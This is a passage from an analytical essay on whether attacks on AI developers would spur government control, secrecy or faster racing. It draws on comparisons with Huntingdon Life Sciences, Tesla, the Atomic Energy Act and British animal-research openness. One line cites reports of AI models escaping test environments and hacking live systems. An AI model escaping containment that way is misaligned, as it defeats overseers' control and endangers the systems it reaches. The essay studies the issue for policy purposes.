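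Huntingdon then lost its insurance broker, Marsh, which pulled out after activists demonstrated outside its offices. In December 2002 Hewitt announced that her department would insure the company worldwide from its own resources, because commercial damage to such firms would seriously harm British scientific and medical research (Hansard, 2002). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* reports that the government had never before insured a commercial company, apart from terrorism cover. This was a riskier commitment than the bank account, because taxpayers might have had to pay if someone had made a large claim. Hewitt said in January 2003 that Huntingdon reimbursed the full cost of arranging the cover, but the department had still recognised "possible contingent liabilities" (Hansard, 2003).

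In return, the state gained no visible control. Hewitt mentioned the recovery of costs in her answers, but no shares, board seat or veto. The Home Office already had power over Huntingdon before the campaign began, because British law requires a licence for animal experiments. When an MP asked whether the department would review the company's licence, a minister replied that he had "no plans to do so", according to Hansard's *Huntingdon Life Sciences*. Huntingdon even moved its parent company to the United States, where shareholders could more easily hide their names from activists, while it still relied on the British government for banking. It later merged into another private company.

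The campaign may partly explain why the government attached so few conditions to its help. A normal insurer might have demanded better treatment of the animals, since cruelty scandals were bad for business. But if ministers had demanded it, they would have seemed to be giving the activists part of what they wanted. A government that rescued an AI developer from attackers might have the same difficulty attaching safety conditions, even if it had wanted them before the attacks.

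Huntingdon is only a partial guide to AI, however. The British government wanted drug testing to continue somewhere in the country but had no wish to run the tests itself. Governments may have more reason to take control of an AI laboratory, because many officials think it could help a country win a war, which a toxicology laboratory can't do.

### The response to attacks on Tesla

In early 2025 people across the United States burned, shot at and spray-painted Tesla cars, showrooms and charging stations. Many were angry with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who was then leading President Trump's effort to shrink the federal government. Federal officials almost immediately described the attacks in the language of national security. On 18 March Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, called them "nothing short of domestic terrorism" in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bondi Statement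 on Violent Attacks Against Tesla Property* (2025). She also promised severe consequences for people who coordinated and funded the attacks "behind the scenes".

Two days later Bondi announced charges against three people accused of using Molotov cocktails in Oregon, Colorado and South Carolina. Each faced between five and 20 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Pamela Bondi Announces Severe Charges Against Violent Tesla Arsonists* (2025). The FBI then set up a task force with the federal agency that investigates arson and explosives, and asked the public to watch for people surveilling Tesla sites, as CP24's *FBI launches task force targeting anti-Tesla ‘domestic terrorism’* (2025) reported. In its own alert, the FBI counted incidents in at least nine states and said that "lone offenders" appeared to be responsible, which cast doubt on Bondi's search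 for organisers.

The government responded more strongly to the attacks on Tesla than to the firebombing of Altman's home. The federal explosives charge in the Altman case carries the same sentencing range, but the officials who spoke that week announced a prosecution but no task force. The number of attacks on Tesla explains part of the difference. Musk's position probably explains some of the rest, since an attack on his company was easy to read as an attack on the administration. An AI developer whose leaders are close to the president could therefore expect more protection than one whose leaders have quarrelled with him.

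The government took no stake in Tesla and gained no new say over what it made. If anything, Tesla had influence over the government, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, held a government post. In June 2025, after a political quarrel with Musk, Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. The threat could have given Trump real leverage over them, but it arose from the quarrel and was unrelated to the arson attacks on Tesla cars.

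### Guards, designations and drones

AI companies can pay for much of their own protection. Meta, which has to report the cost to its shareholders, was spending more than $20 million a year on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, before the attacks of April 2026. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so it did not have to publish a comparable figure. Private guards give officials no power over a company. A developer that can afford them also needs less police protection, so protecting it is less likely to lead to state control.

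The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, would create a more lasting tie between developers and the state. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new sector would include frontier models, the companies that develop them, chips, data centres and the systems that developers use to test and align their models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight such sectors, would lead the government's work on cyber threats to AI.

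Companies in a designated sector get help from the government, often for free. According to Johnson, this help includes threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack. Designation also affects which companies agencies prioritize when resources are limited.

A designated developer would have to tell the government more, but it would still decide for itself what to train and release. Designation does not give the government shares in a company or the power to approve its products. One of the 16 existing sectors covers commercial facilities such as casinos and shopping malls, which the government does not run. The federal government strictly controls some sectors, such as nuclear power, but it does so under separate laws. The clearest duty attached to designation comes from a 2022 law, which directs CISA to require many companies in these sectors to report serious cyber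 incidents within 72 hours.

The case for designation also doesn't depend on the firebombing. In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that so many services rely on a few AI models that one attack could spread across several industries. Johnson gives examples far more serious than the firebombing, including Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres and AI models that escaped from test environments and hacked live systems. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to gain the status eventually, perhaps as part of an existing sector. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. Until officials settle that, no single agency would be well placed to turn protection into control.

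A bill in Congress would give private companies some of the state's powers. The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would let the owners of designated sites jam, net or shoot down threatening drones, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. Its Senate sponsor is Tom Cotton, who also asked the Justice Department to look into opposition to data centres. Cotton said large AI data centres could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security judged them high-risk. Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, had said in May 2026 that he worried about domestic terrorists using $3,000 drones.

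Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, called the bill the "privatization of a sovereign enforcement power". She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that companies with profit motives and little public accountability would gain the authority to destroy aircraft. She fears that the companies would become more like the state, which is almost the opposite of the absorption warning. Homeland Security would still choose the sites and oversee the training, so a company that wanted to keep its weapons would have a reason to stay on good terms with the department. This would give the department some influence, but a weak basis for telling a developer how to build its models.

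### How control could grow

Well before the attacks, a group of AI governance researchers described a gradual route to control that they called soft nationalization, in which the US government would gain influence over frontier developers through many separate measures without taking full ownership. They expected officials to add measures as national security concerns grew, and to buy a company outright only as a last resort.

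The mildest measures give the government information. Developers might have to report large training runs, open their laboratories to inspectors, or accept permanent government liaisons, much as nuclear power plants have resident federal inspectors. The government could then bind developers more closely through contracts and joint research. If it required security clearances for leading researchers, officials could in effect decide who worked on the most capable models. A licensing system would go further, because a developer would need permission to train a large model or take on an important customer.

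Officials could also take over a developer's management, as they did in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose chief executives they replaced. The government could also own shares, from a small stake to a majority like the one it took in General Motors in 2009. A golden share falls between these. It lets its holder veto certain decisions, so it can give a government more control than billions of dollars of ordinary stock. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker.

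The researchers doubted that the government would take full ownership of AI developers because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into AI and the largest developers are tightly integrated into companies such as Google. A buyout would be enormously expensive and might slow the innovation that officials wanted to protect. Officials could probably get most of what they wanted at lower cost.

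One reader objected that much of the list was ordinary regulation or purchasing, and that calling it nationalization could turn people against sensible oversight. The researchers largely agreed. This matters for the argument about attacks because if a reporting rule counts as absorption, then absorption is common and mostly harmless. A better test of absorption is whether officials can force a developer to train, release or withhold a model.

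Control could also start informally. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory. They say their bosses would just like to follow its progress, and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. The post argues that laws on exporting military technology are already broad enough to make refusing unwise, and that friendly visits could turn into legal control as the technology became more powerful. The author admits to having no expertise in law or government and relied partly on chatbots for the legal analysis, so a lawyer would need to confirm the claim about export laws.

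In both accounts, governments act because AI is becoming powerful. The three hypothetical scenarios in the soft nationalization paper are rival countries hiring away American scientists, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and a start-up whose software makes it easy to design deadly viruses. None involves an attack on a developer. An attack could still make the informal route easier, since FBI agents who come to discuss a firebomb have a good reason to keep visiting. But they would mostly learn about threats and building layouts, and someone more senior would have to decide separately to turn those visits into oversight of the models.

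### Contracts, delays and shares in 2026

The most aggressive attempt to control a developer in early 2026 came before the firebombing. In February the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

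Hegseth chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. The government had used its power as a customer to try to change what a developer allowed its models to do. That is much closer to absorption than anything that happened to Huntingdon or Tesla. Anthropic could refuse partly because it had many other customers and could go to court. The dispute was about military use, and nobody involved needed an attack on a developer to justify their position.

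By the summer the government was also affecting when models came out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model shortly before news broke of the talks about a stake. Delaying the release of a finished model meets part of the test for control, but it is much less control than deciding what a company trains. Officials' fear of hacking is a more likely reason for the delay than the attack in April.

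The idea of a government stake predates the attacks. Altman first pitched it to the administration in 2025 as part of a plan for an American sovereign wealth fund, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Trump said publicly on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By then his administration had taken stakes in Intel and IBM. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake in the AI companies, but that neither his plan nor Trump's had a legal mechanism.

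In early July, OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a 5 percent government stake in the company, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, Tom's Hardware reported. The talks were still "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

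A 5 percent shareholder can't normally tell a company what to do. Even the government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel came without a seat on the board. The larger concern is the conflict of interest that Axios pointed out. If the government owned part of OpenAI and officials delayed the release of a model, the public's fund could lose money. A small stake might therefore make the state a more lenient regulator without giving it control. Owning half the company, as Sanders proposed, could give it control.

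Supporters of the stakes talked about sharing the gains from AI, and nobody in these reports cited violence as a reason. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as taking place amid scrutiny over model misuse and over whether Americans would benefit from the industry's enormous valuations.

An attack on an AI developer would not give a president the legal authority to seize its laboratory either. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. A president who seized an AI laboratory after a firebombing would face the same objection, with a weaker emergency to justify the seizure. The president would do better to rely on existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act,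 or to ask Congress for a new one.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The United States once took over an entire technology by law. During the Second World War, the federal government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the work under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, along with the plants that produced them. The Act also barred private patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons.

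Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But they worked under contract, and the government decided how much material to produce and how to use it. A state that absorbed AI developers could use the same arrangement, with each company keeping its name and most of its staff.

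Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because the bomb had destroyed two cities the year before and American officials expected the Soviet Union to build one too. No group of citizens had been attacking physicists, and the closest thing to an attack was espionage. In February 1946, while Congress was still working on the law, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic secrets, and legislators tightened the bill's secrecy provisions. If that is a guide, the theft of an advanced model by a foreign government would do far more than a firebombing to bring about a government takeover of AI developers.

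The Manhattan Project was also unusually easy to place under a state monopoly because the government had paid for it from the start. The Act mostly moved public property from the Army to a civilian agency. No shareholders lost their investments, and no commercial customers depended on the project. When companies later became interested in nuclear power, Congress loosened the monopoly with a 1954 law that let them own reactors under licence. Frontier AI began in private companies and already has an enormous market. The government would need a much stronger reason to take it over, though a weapon as decisive as the atomic bomb might be reason enough.

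### What an attack adds to a rising chance

Pressure for state control was growing before April 2026 and continued for reasons unrelated to the attacks. If a government took over a developer after an attack, the timing would therefore be weak evidence that the attack caused the takeover. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much an attack might have contributed.

Suppose that, without any attack, the chance that the government takes control of at least one frontier developer is 2 percent in the first year. For as long as no takeover has happened, the chance rises by two points each year, reaching 10 percent in the fifth. The chance of no takeover in five years is then 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 73 percent, so the chance of a takeover is about 27 percent. Now suppose that an attack multiplies the chance of a takeover by 1.5 in each year it affects.

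| Invented case | Chance in each of the five years | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 27% |
| Attack in year 1, affecting two years | 3%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 29% |
| Attack in year 4, affecting two years | 2%, 4%, 6%, 12%, 15% | 34% |
| Attack in year 1, affecting all five years | 3%, 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% | 38% |

An early attack whose effect fades adds only about two percentage points to the chance that the government takes over a developer within five years. If a takeover did follow such an attack, many people would blame the attack, but there would be a better than 90% chance that the government would have taken over a developer within those five years anyway.

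The same attack adds about seven points if it comes in the fourth year, when officials are already close to acting. If they have already drafted an order and are waiting for an occasion to sign it, a firebombing could provide one. Attacks would then become more dangerous as AI became more powerful, even if the attackers did nothing new. An attack with a lasting effect would be worse still, adding about 11 points. The effect could last if the attack led to a permanent office or legal power, which officials could later use for other purposes.

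The weakest assumption is that an attack raises the chance of absorption by half. Neither Huntingdon nor Tesla came under state control after far longer campaigns than AI companies have faced, which suggests a smaller effect. An attack could also postpone absorption, if officials feared seeming to reward the attacker. However, the British and American governments didn't want to run Huntingdon or Tesla. In February 2026, by contrast, the Defense Department was already trying to dictate how the military could use an AI company's models, so an attack on a developer could give officials a pretext for control they already want.

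## Secrecy in laboratories under threat

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicted that laboratories under attack would hide their research, cancel external audits and strip whistleblowers of protection. A company could do much of this without government help.

A threatened organisation will probably start by hiding the names and workplaces of its staff, since an attacker could use them. It may then turn away visitors, including outside auditors, because any of them might be scouting the building. Managers will ask officials to keep any records the government holds about the organisation confidential, and legislators may add an exemption to a disclosure law. The organisation may also begin to see internal critics as possible leakers. A nervous security team might hold it against an AI researcher that she thinks her employer's models could kill everyone, because the man accused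 of attacking Altman's home shares that fear.

Some of this secrecy is harmless, such as hiding an executive's address, but hiding a safety test that went badly could do the public great harm. Attacks therefore make a catastrophe more likely through secrecy only if they lead companies to hide their work as well as information about their staff. Animal research in Britain is a long-running test of whether attacks have this effect, because its laboratories faced decades of violence, including the Huntingdon campaign, and later became more open.

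### How British laboratories hid

Bella Lear made hundreds of visits to research facilities while trying to persuade scientists to talk about their work. In Roe, Lear and Mackenzie's *Commentaries on experimenting with openness and engagement*, she recalls windowless animal facilities in basements, on top floors and in service yards, behind several layers of security. Institutions banned cameras except for research, and they trained staff not to tell anyone where they worked. One university refused at the last minute to let a group of doctoral students run a stand at the local science festival. Some senior managers did not know that their university had an animal facility, and Lear heard senior figures proudly and wrongly announce that their institution did no such research. Secrecy meant to protect the facilities from attackers also prevented these managers from checking how well they were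 run.

The government had a legal reason to stay silent. Section 24 of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 makes it a crime for officials to disclose information they received through their work under the Act if they have reason to think it was given in confidence. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on the review of Section 24 of ASPA*, this could cover licence applications, inspection reports and letters about broken rules. Officials could not release such material even if the laboratory had no objection.

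The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to ask for government records but exempts anything that another law forbids officials to disclose. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a campaign group, asked for information about research licences anyway. It won at a tribunal but lost in the High Court and then, in 2008, in the Court of Appeal (*British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection v Home Office & Anor*).

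Violence helped to keep section 24 in place, but the Huntingdon campaign can't explain why it exists, because Parliament passed it 13 years before the campaign began. In 2001 a minister told Parliament that he was weighing freedom of information against the need to protect scientists from "animal rights extremists" (Hansard, 2001). The Independent reported that a House of Lords committee called for repeal the next year to dispel a climate of secrecy and distrust. Hellier's *Transparency in Animal Research* describes what followed. The Home Office decided in 2004 to keep section 24 because scientists were worried about losing it. In 2014 it proposed a replacement that would still have protected people, places and intellectual property, but it never published the results of its consultation. Ten years later it had no plans to revisit the matter.

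Section 24 did not protect information about laboratories well. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *The Home Office's review of Section 24 of ASPA* points out that it covered only the Home Office and not the universities that had supplied the information. Someone who wanted to find a laboratory could ask a public university the same question.

In a case that ended in 2024, the Home Office was still citing old attacks to justify secrecy. Deborah Cox had asked it which public bodies held licences to use animals. Sixty-one had already told her they did, and she wanted the names of the other 21. The Home Office refused on health and safety grounds. Its examples included a bombing 34 years earlier, a blackmail conviction 20 years earlier and the theft of a body from a grave 18 years earlier, according to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Deborah Cox v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024).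 The Home Office also cited 43 arrests between July 2021 and July 2022, but the tribunal understood that most or all of them concerned one private business that bred animals for research.

The tribunal ordered the Home Office to hand over the list. It accepted that staff had faced distressing behaviour, but officials had not shown that naming the institutions would be likely to endanger anyone. Many of the institutions had already named themselves. An AI company that cites threats as a reason to withhold information should likewise have to show how disclosing it would add to the danger its staff already face.

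### The Concordat on Openness

British laboratories gave up much of this secrecy voluntarily. In October 2012 about 40 universities, charities and companies promised to become more open, and in May 2014 they launched the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. Its signatories agree to explain when, how and why they use animals, communicate better with the media and the public, give people chances to learn about the research, and report their progress every year.

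A generation ago, staff at UK institutions that do animal research were not supposed to say where they worked, but many of these institutions have since signed a concordat on openness. Hobson and Cruddace (2025), in *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025*, count 72 signatories in 2014, 121 in 2019 and 129 in 2025. Of the 129, 83 carry out animal research. In the year to May 2025, 57 of those 83 let outsiders visit their animal facilities, 49 published how severe their procedures had actually been, and 20 published minutes of the committees that review the ethics of experiments. The signatories supplied these figures and outsiders check few of them, but anyone can look at the signatories' websites. In July 2026, the University of Manchester's *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* (2026) reported that 69 institutions and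 funders had published their animal research statistics for the previous year.

The laboratories still mostly decide what outsiders see. Many of the visitors were students or staff from other institutions, and only six signatories let journalists in. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* describes "selective openness" as the apparent norm in the field. Ipsos MORI's *Openness in Animal Research* (2013) describes day-long discussions with small groups of the public in Manchester, London and Cardiff, held while research organisations were drafting the Concordat. The participants wanted more information, and they wanted people with no stake in the research to scrutinise it. They doubted that laboratories would report their own most serious breaches.

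Government inspectors kept visiting British laboratories throughout the secretive years, so someone outside was checking their work even when the public knew very little about it. Few AI developers face comparable inspections. If a developer turned away the auditors it had invited, it might have no outside scrutiny left.

### Why the laboratories opened

One explanation is that scientists finally felt safe. The case for openness was already familiar during the violent years. In 2005 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, urged researchers to publish more about their use of animals. Times Higher Education's *Forgo anonymity, scientists told* reported that most scientists welcomed the idea, but that few of those involved would speak publicly because they feared intimidation and violence. Jarrett, the head of the research advocacy group that runs the Concordat, credits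 a large later fall in crime to changes in the law, huge policing efforts and the imprisonment of the main extremists in the slide presentation *A step-change in openness*. Carbone (2021), in *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, thinks the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 may have made laboratories safe enough for something like the Concordat.

But the laboratories did not open as soon as the violence fell. One of Jarrett's slides reads "2010 - It seemed the job was done". The promise of openness came in 2012, after a poll that year found that 66 percent of the public could accept animal experiments for medical research, down from 76 percent in 2010. Times Higher Education's *Animal research* (2014) says this fall prompted the change. Imperial College London, a signatory, reports that 40 percent of people in the 2012 poll wanted to know more before forming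 a firm opinion. *Critiquing imaginaries of ‘the public’ in UK dialogue around animal research* traces the Concordat to suspicions of secrecy.

The poll is poor evidence that secrecy had reduced support for researchers. Acceptance held steady from 2002 to 2010, when many laboratories were secretive, and fell again to 64 percent in 2014 as they opened up. The timing does suggest that research leaders believed secrecy was hurting them and acted on that belief. They probably needed both this belief and safety to act, since earlier appeals for openness had achieved little while scientists were afraid, and safety alone had not made institutions change.

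Activism against animal research has been rising again, but Hobson and Cruddace found that it had not affected most signatories' work on openness. Signatories complained more about a lack of time and resources. Organisations that have built websites, trained spokespeople and grown used to visitors seem less likely to respond to hostility with secrecy than those that have always kept quiet.

The link between violence and secrecy looks weaker in the United States. Carbone, who worked as a laboratory veterinarian there, says that American activists were never quite as violent as British ones. Yet when he asked 20 private American universities how many mice and rats they used, only five told him. An American openness agreement began only in 2025, 11 years after the British one. Weaker reporting laws explain some of this, but Carbone also thinks the threat felt just as real to American researchers.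 If he is right, laboratories can become secretive without many attacks, and a few frightening incidents might have the same effect on AI companies.

The delays are also discouraging. Jarrett's account suggests the worst was over by about 2010, but the Concordat took another four years, and section 24 was still in force more than a decade later. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a few years of similar secrecy could cover several generations of increasingly capable models.

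### Other reasons for secrecy at AI companies

AI companies were becoming more secretive well before anyone attacked them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could see sensitive projects, added fingerprint scans and kept some technology on isolated computers, because it feared foreign spies. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some employees were raising concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

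An arrest in October 2026 gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to worry about spies. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, put it there to record confidential discussions. They charged him with intercepting oral communications, not with working for a foreign government.

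Officials were much quicker to speak of national security in response to the hidden microphone than they had been after the firebombing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the country had to win the "global super intelligence race". Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney who had spoken of terrorism only conditionally in April, now said that protecting the region's technology was "a matter of national security".

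The alleged bugging is more likely than the firebombing to make OpenAI distrust its own staff, because the man accused of the firebombing was a stranger from Texas, while Alfozan had worked at the company for more than a year. After Alfozan's arrest, a security team would have good reason to watch employees who linger near meetings they have no part in, but an honest whistleblower gathering evidence about a dangerous product might behave in much the same way. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. These recruits may well bring strict need-to-know habits.

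Companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" copying, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can make this harder by hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this also deprives outside researchers of one of the best ways to see how the model reached its answer.

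Finally, a developer may restrict a model because it is dangerous to release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Although the firebombing happened the same month, Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. Threats against AI companies were still rising in July, so a drop in danger to staff can't explain the wider release.

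### What the threats have changed

The best evidence that violence has made companies more guarded is a July report in The Wall Street Journal that executives were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products. The Journal also describes a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. Also in July, Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were spending millions of dollars to protect their executives.

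A change in how executives talk about AI could be more serious than spending on guards, which doesn't deprive the public of any information. Several executives have warned publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, and one who thinks such warnings inspire attackers may stop giving them. Voters and legislators would then hear less about the danger from the people closest to it. But executives could also respond by explaining their safety work in more detail to try to calm people. The Journal reported that they were reconsidering how they talk about AI, not that they had stopped giving warnings.

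### Outside evaluators and disclosure laws

The evidence so far is against the prediction that laboratories would cancel external audits. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

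In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had found the recorder in its conference room less than two months earlier. Neither a firebombing nor an alleged spy on the staff led it to keep evaluators out, so the link between danger and secrecy must be fairly weak, at least at this level of threat.

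The evidence is stronger because it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of both companies, according to the Journal, so if threats made companies turn evaluators away, these two should have been among the first to do it. However, they are also among the most prominent AI companies and face heavy pressure to prove that their models are safe. They might have opened further, or sooner, without the attacks. Under the agreements, a company could also quietly disclose less by redacting more on security grounds, while still admitting evaluators.

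Three state laws also require more openness from large AI developers, but only Illinois adopted its law after the attacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, with incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states had adopted these laws before the firebombing, so the laws are not evidence of how legislators respond to violence. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, three months after the firebombing. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

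Disclosure laws can still weaken through their exemptions, as British freedom of information law did through section 24. California lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that feared for its staff could try to use the public safety exemption. But California requires the developer to keep the full version for five years and, unlike section 24, to describe and justify what it has removed, as far as those concerns allow.

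### How to recognise an effect of attacks

A company has reasons to hide different things from different threats. An arsonist needs names, addresses and schedules. A spy wants code and the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, a competitor wants methods and plans, and a criminal hacker wants to use the model itself. If companies began removing researchers' names from safety reports or keeping the locations of public events secret, the most likely cause would be fear of violence. These changes would do little to make AI more dangerous, but they would make it harder to find and question the people responsible for a report.

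The clearest sign of real harm would be a company that ended an evaluator's access, or withheld test results of a kind it used to publish, soon after an attack on its people, while rivals that had not been attacked but faced the same spies and competitors made no such change. If those rivals also became more secretive, espionage or commerce would explain the change equally well. The company's own explanation would not be enough, because protecting staff is a more sympathetic reason for secrecy than not wanting anyone to see the results. Researchers would need to ask, as the tribunal did in Cox's case, how the missing information could have helped an attacker. A home address could help an attacker find someone, but it is hard to see how a model's score on a safety test could.

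California's redaction notices could provide some of the evidence. Researchers could count how often each developer cites public safety before and after an attack, and compare companies that were attacked with companies that were not. They would have little earlier data for the April firebombing, because the law had been in force for only about three months, but they would have more for any later attack.

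## Faster racing and weaker international cooperation

Even if an attack led a government to treat AI as a national security matter, the five-step argument would still need its last step, that the government's response makes a catastrophe more likely. Besides crackdowns and secrecy, the two remaining possible harms are racing, in which rivals cut precautions to reach a capability first, and the loss of any chance that the United States and China will agree to slow down together.

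### Would threatened leaders speed up?

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that threatened leaders would speed up AI development, which it calls "fear-driven acceleration", but gives no evidence for this. For the prediction to come true, a frightened executive would have to become impatient rather than cautious, believe that more advanced AI would protect him, and run a company that could still go faster.

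Research on people who have lived through war gives mixed support to the idea that fear makes people impatient. In *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (2012), Maarten Voors and colleagues ran experiments with villagers in Burundi after years of civil war. People with more exposure to violence took more risks and were less willing to wait for a larger payment. In *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), Michael Callen and colleagues found that Afghans who had experienced violence and had just recalled something frightening had a stronger preference for a certain payment over a gamble. An executive who reacted like the Burundians might rush a release, while one who reacted like the Afghans might delay it. Neither study is strong evidence of how a rich person with bodyguards would decide when to release a model.

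The belief that better technology brings safety makes more sense for a government that fears a rival state than for an executive who fears a petrol bomb attack, because a better language model won't stop the attack. An executive might still reason that the threats will end once the technology exists and people have stopped arguing about whether to build it.

If fear of attacks led executives to move faster, the effect would probably show up in shorter testing before releases. They can't make chips arrive sooner, and testing is what they could cut most quickly. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic cut their testing because of the April attacks, and both gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn.

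Some people's intuition is that fear would slow AI researchers down. *Taking political violence seriously*, a forum post arguing that violence is impractical, describes a friend who thought killings would leave researchers too scared to continue. The post's author partly agreed, and would be terrified to carry on if even one in five AI researchers were dead. But that would be mass murder on a scale the author thinks nearly impossible to organise, so it is little evidence of what one firebomb would do. The prediction that fear speeds people up also rests on intuition.

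There is better evidence that people cut corners when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game where going faster brought rewards but could be dangerous. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know how long it would last. The experiment tested whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development.

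Participants in a game have much less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests how an attack could make a developer rush even if it frightened no one. If arsonists burned one developer's data centre, that developer would fall behind and might skip safety work to catch up, even if the government did nothing.

Politicians can also push for speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the administration was already pushing for speed before the April attacks.

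### A model of the race

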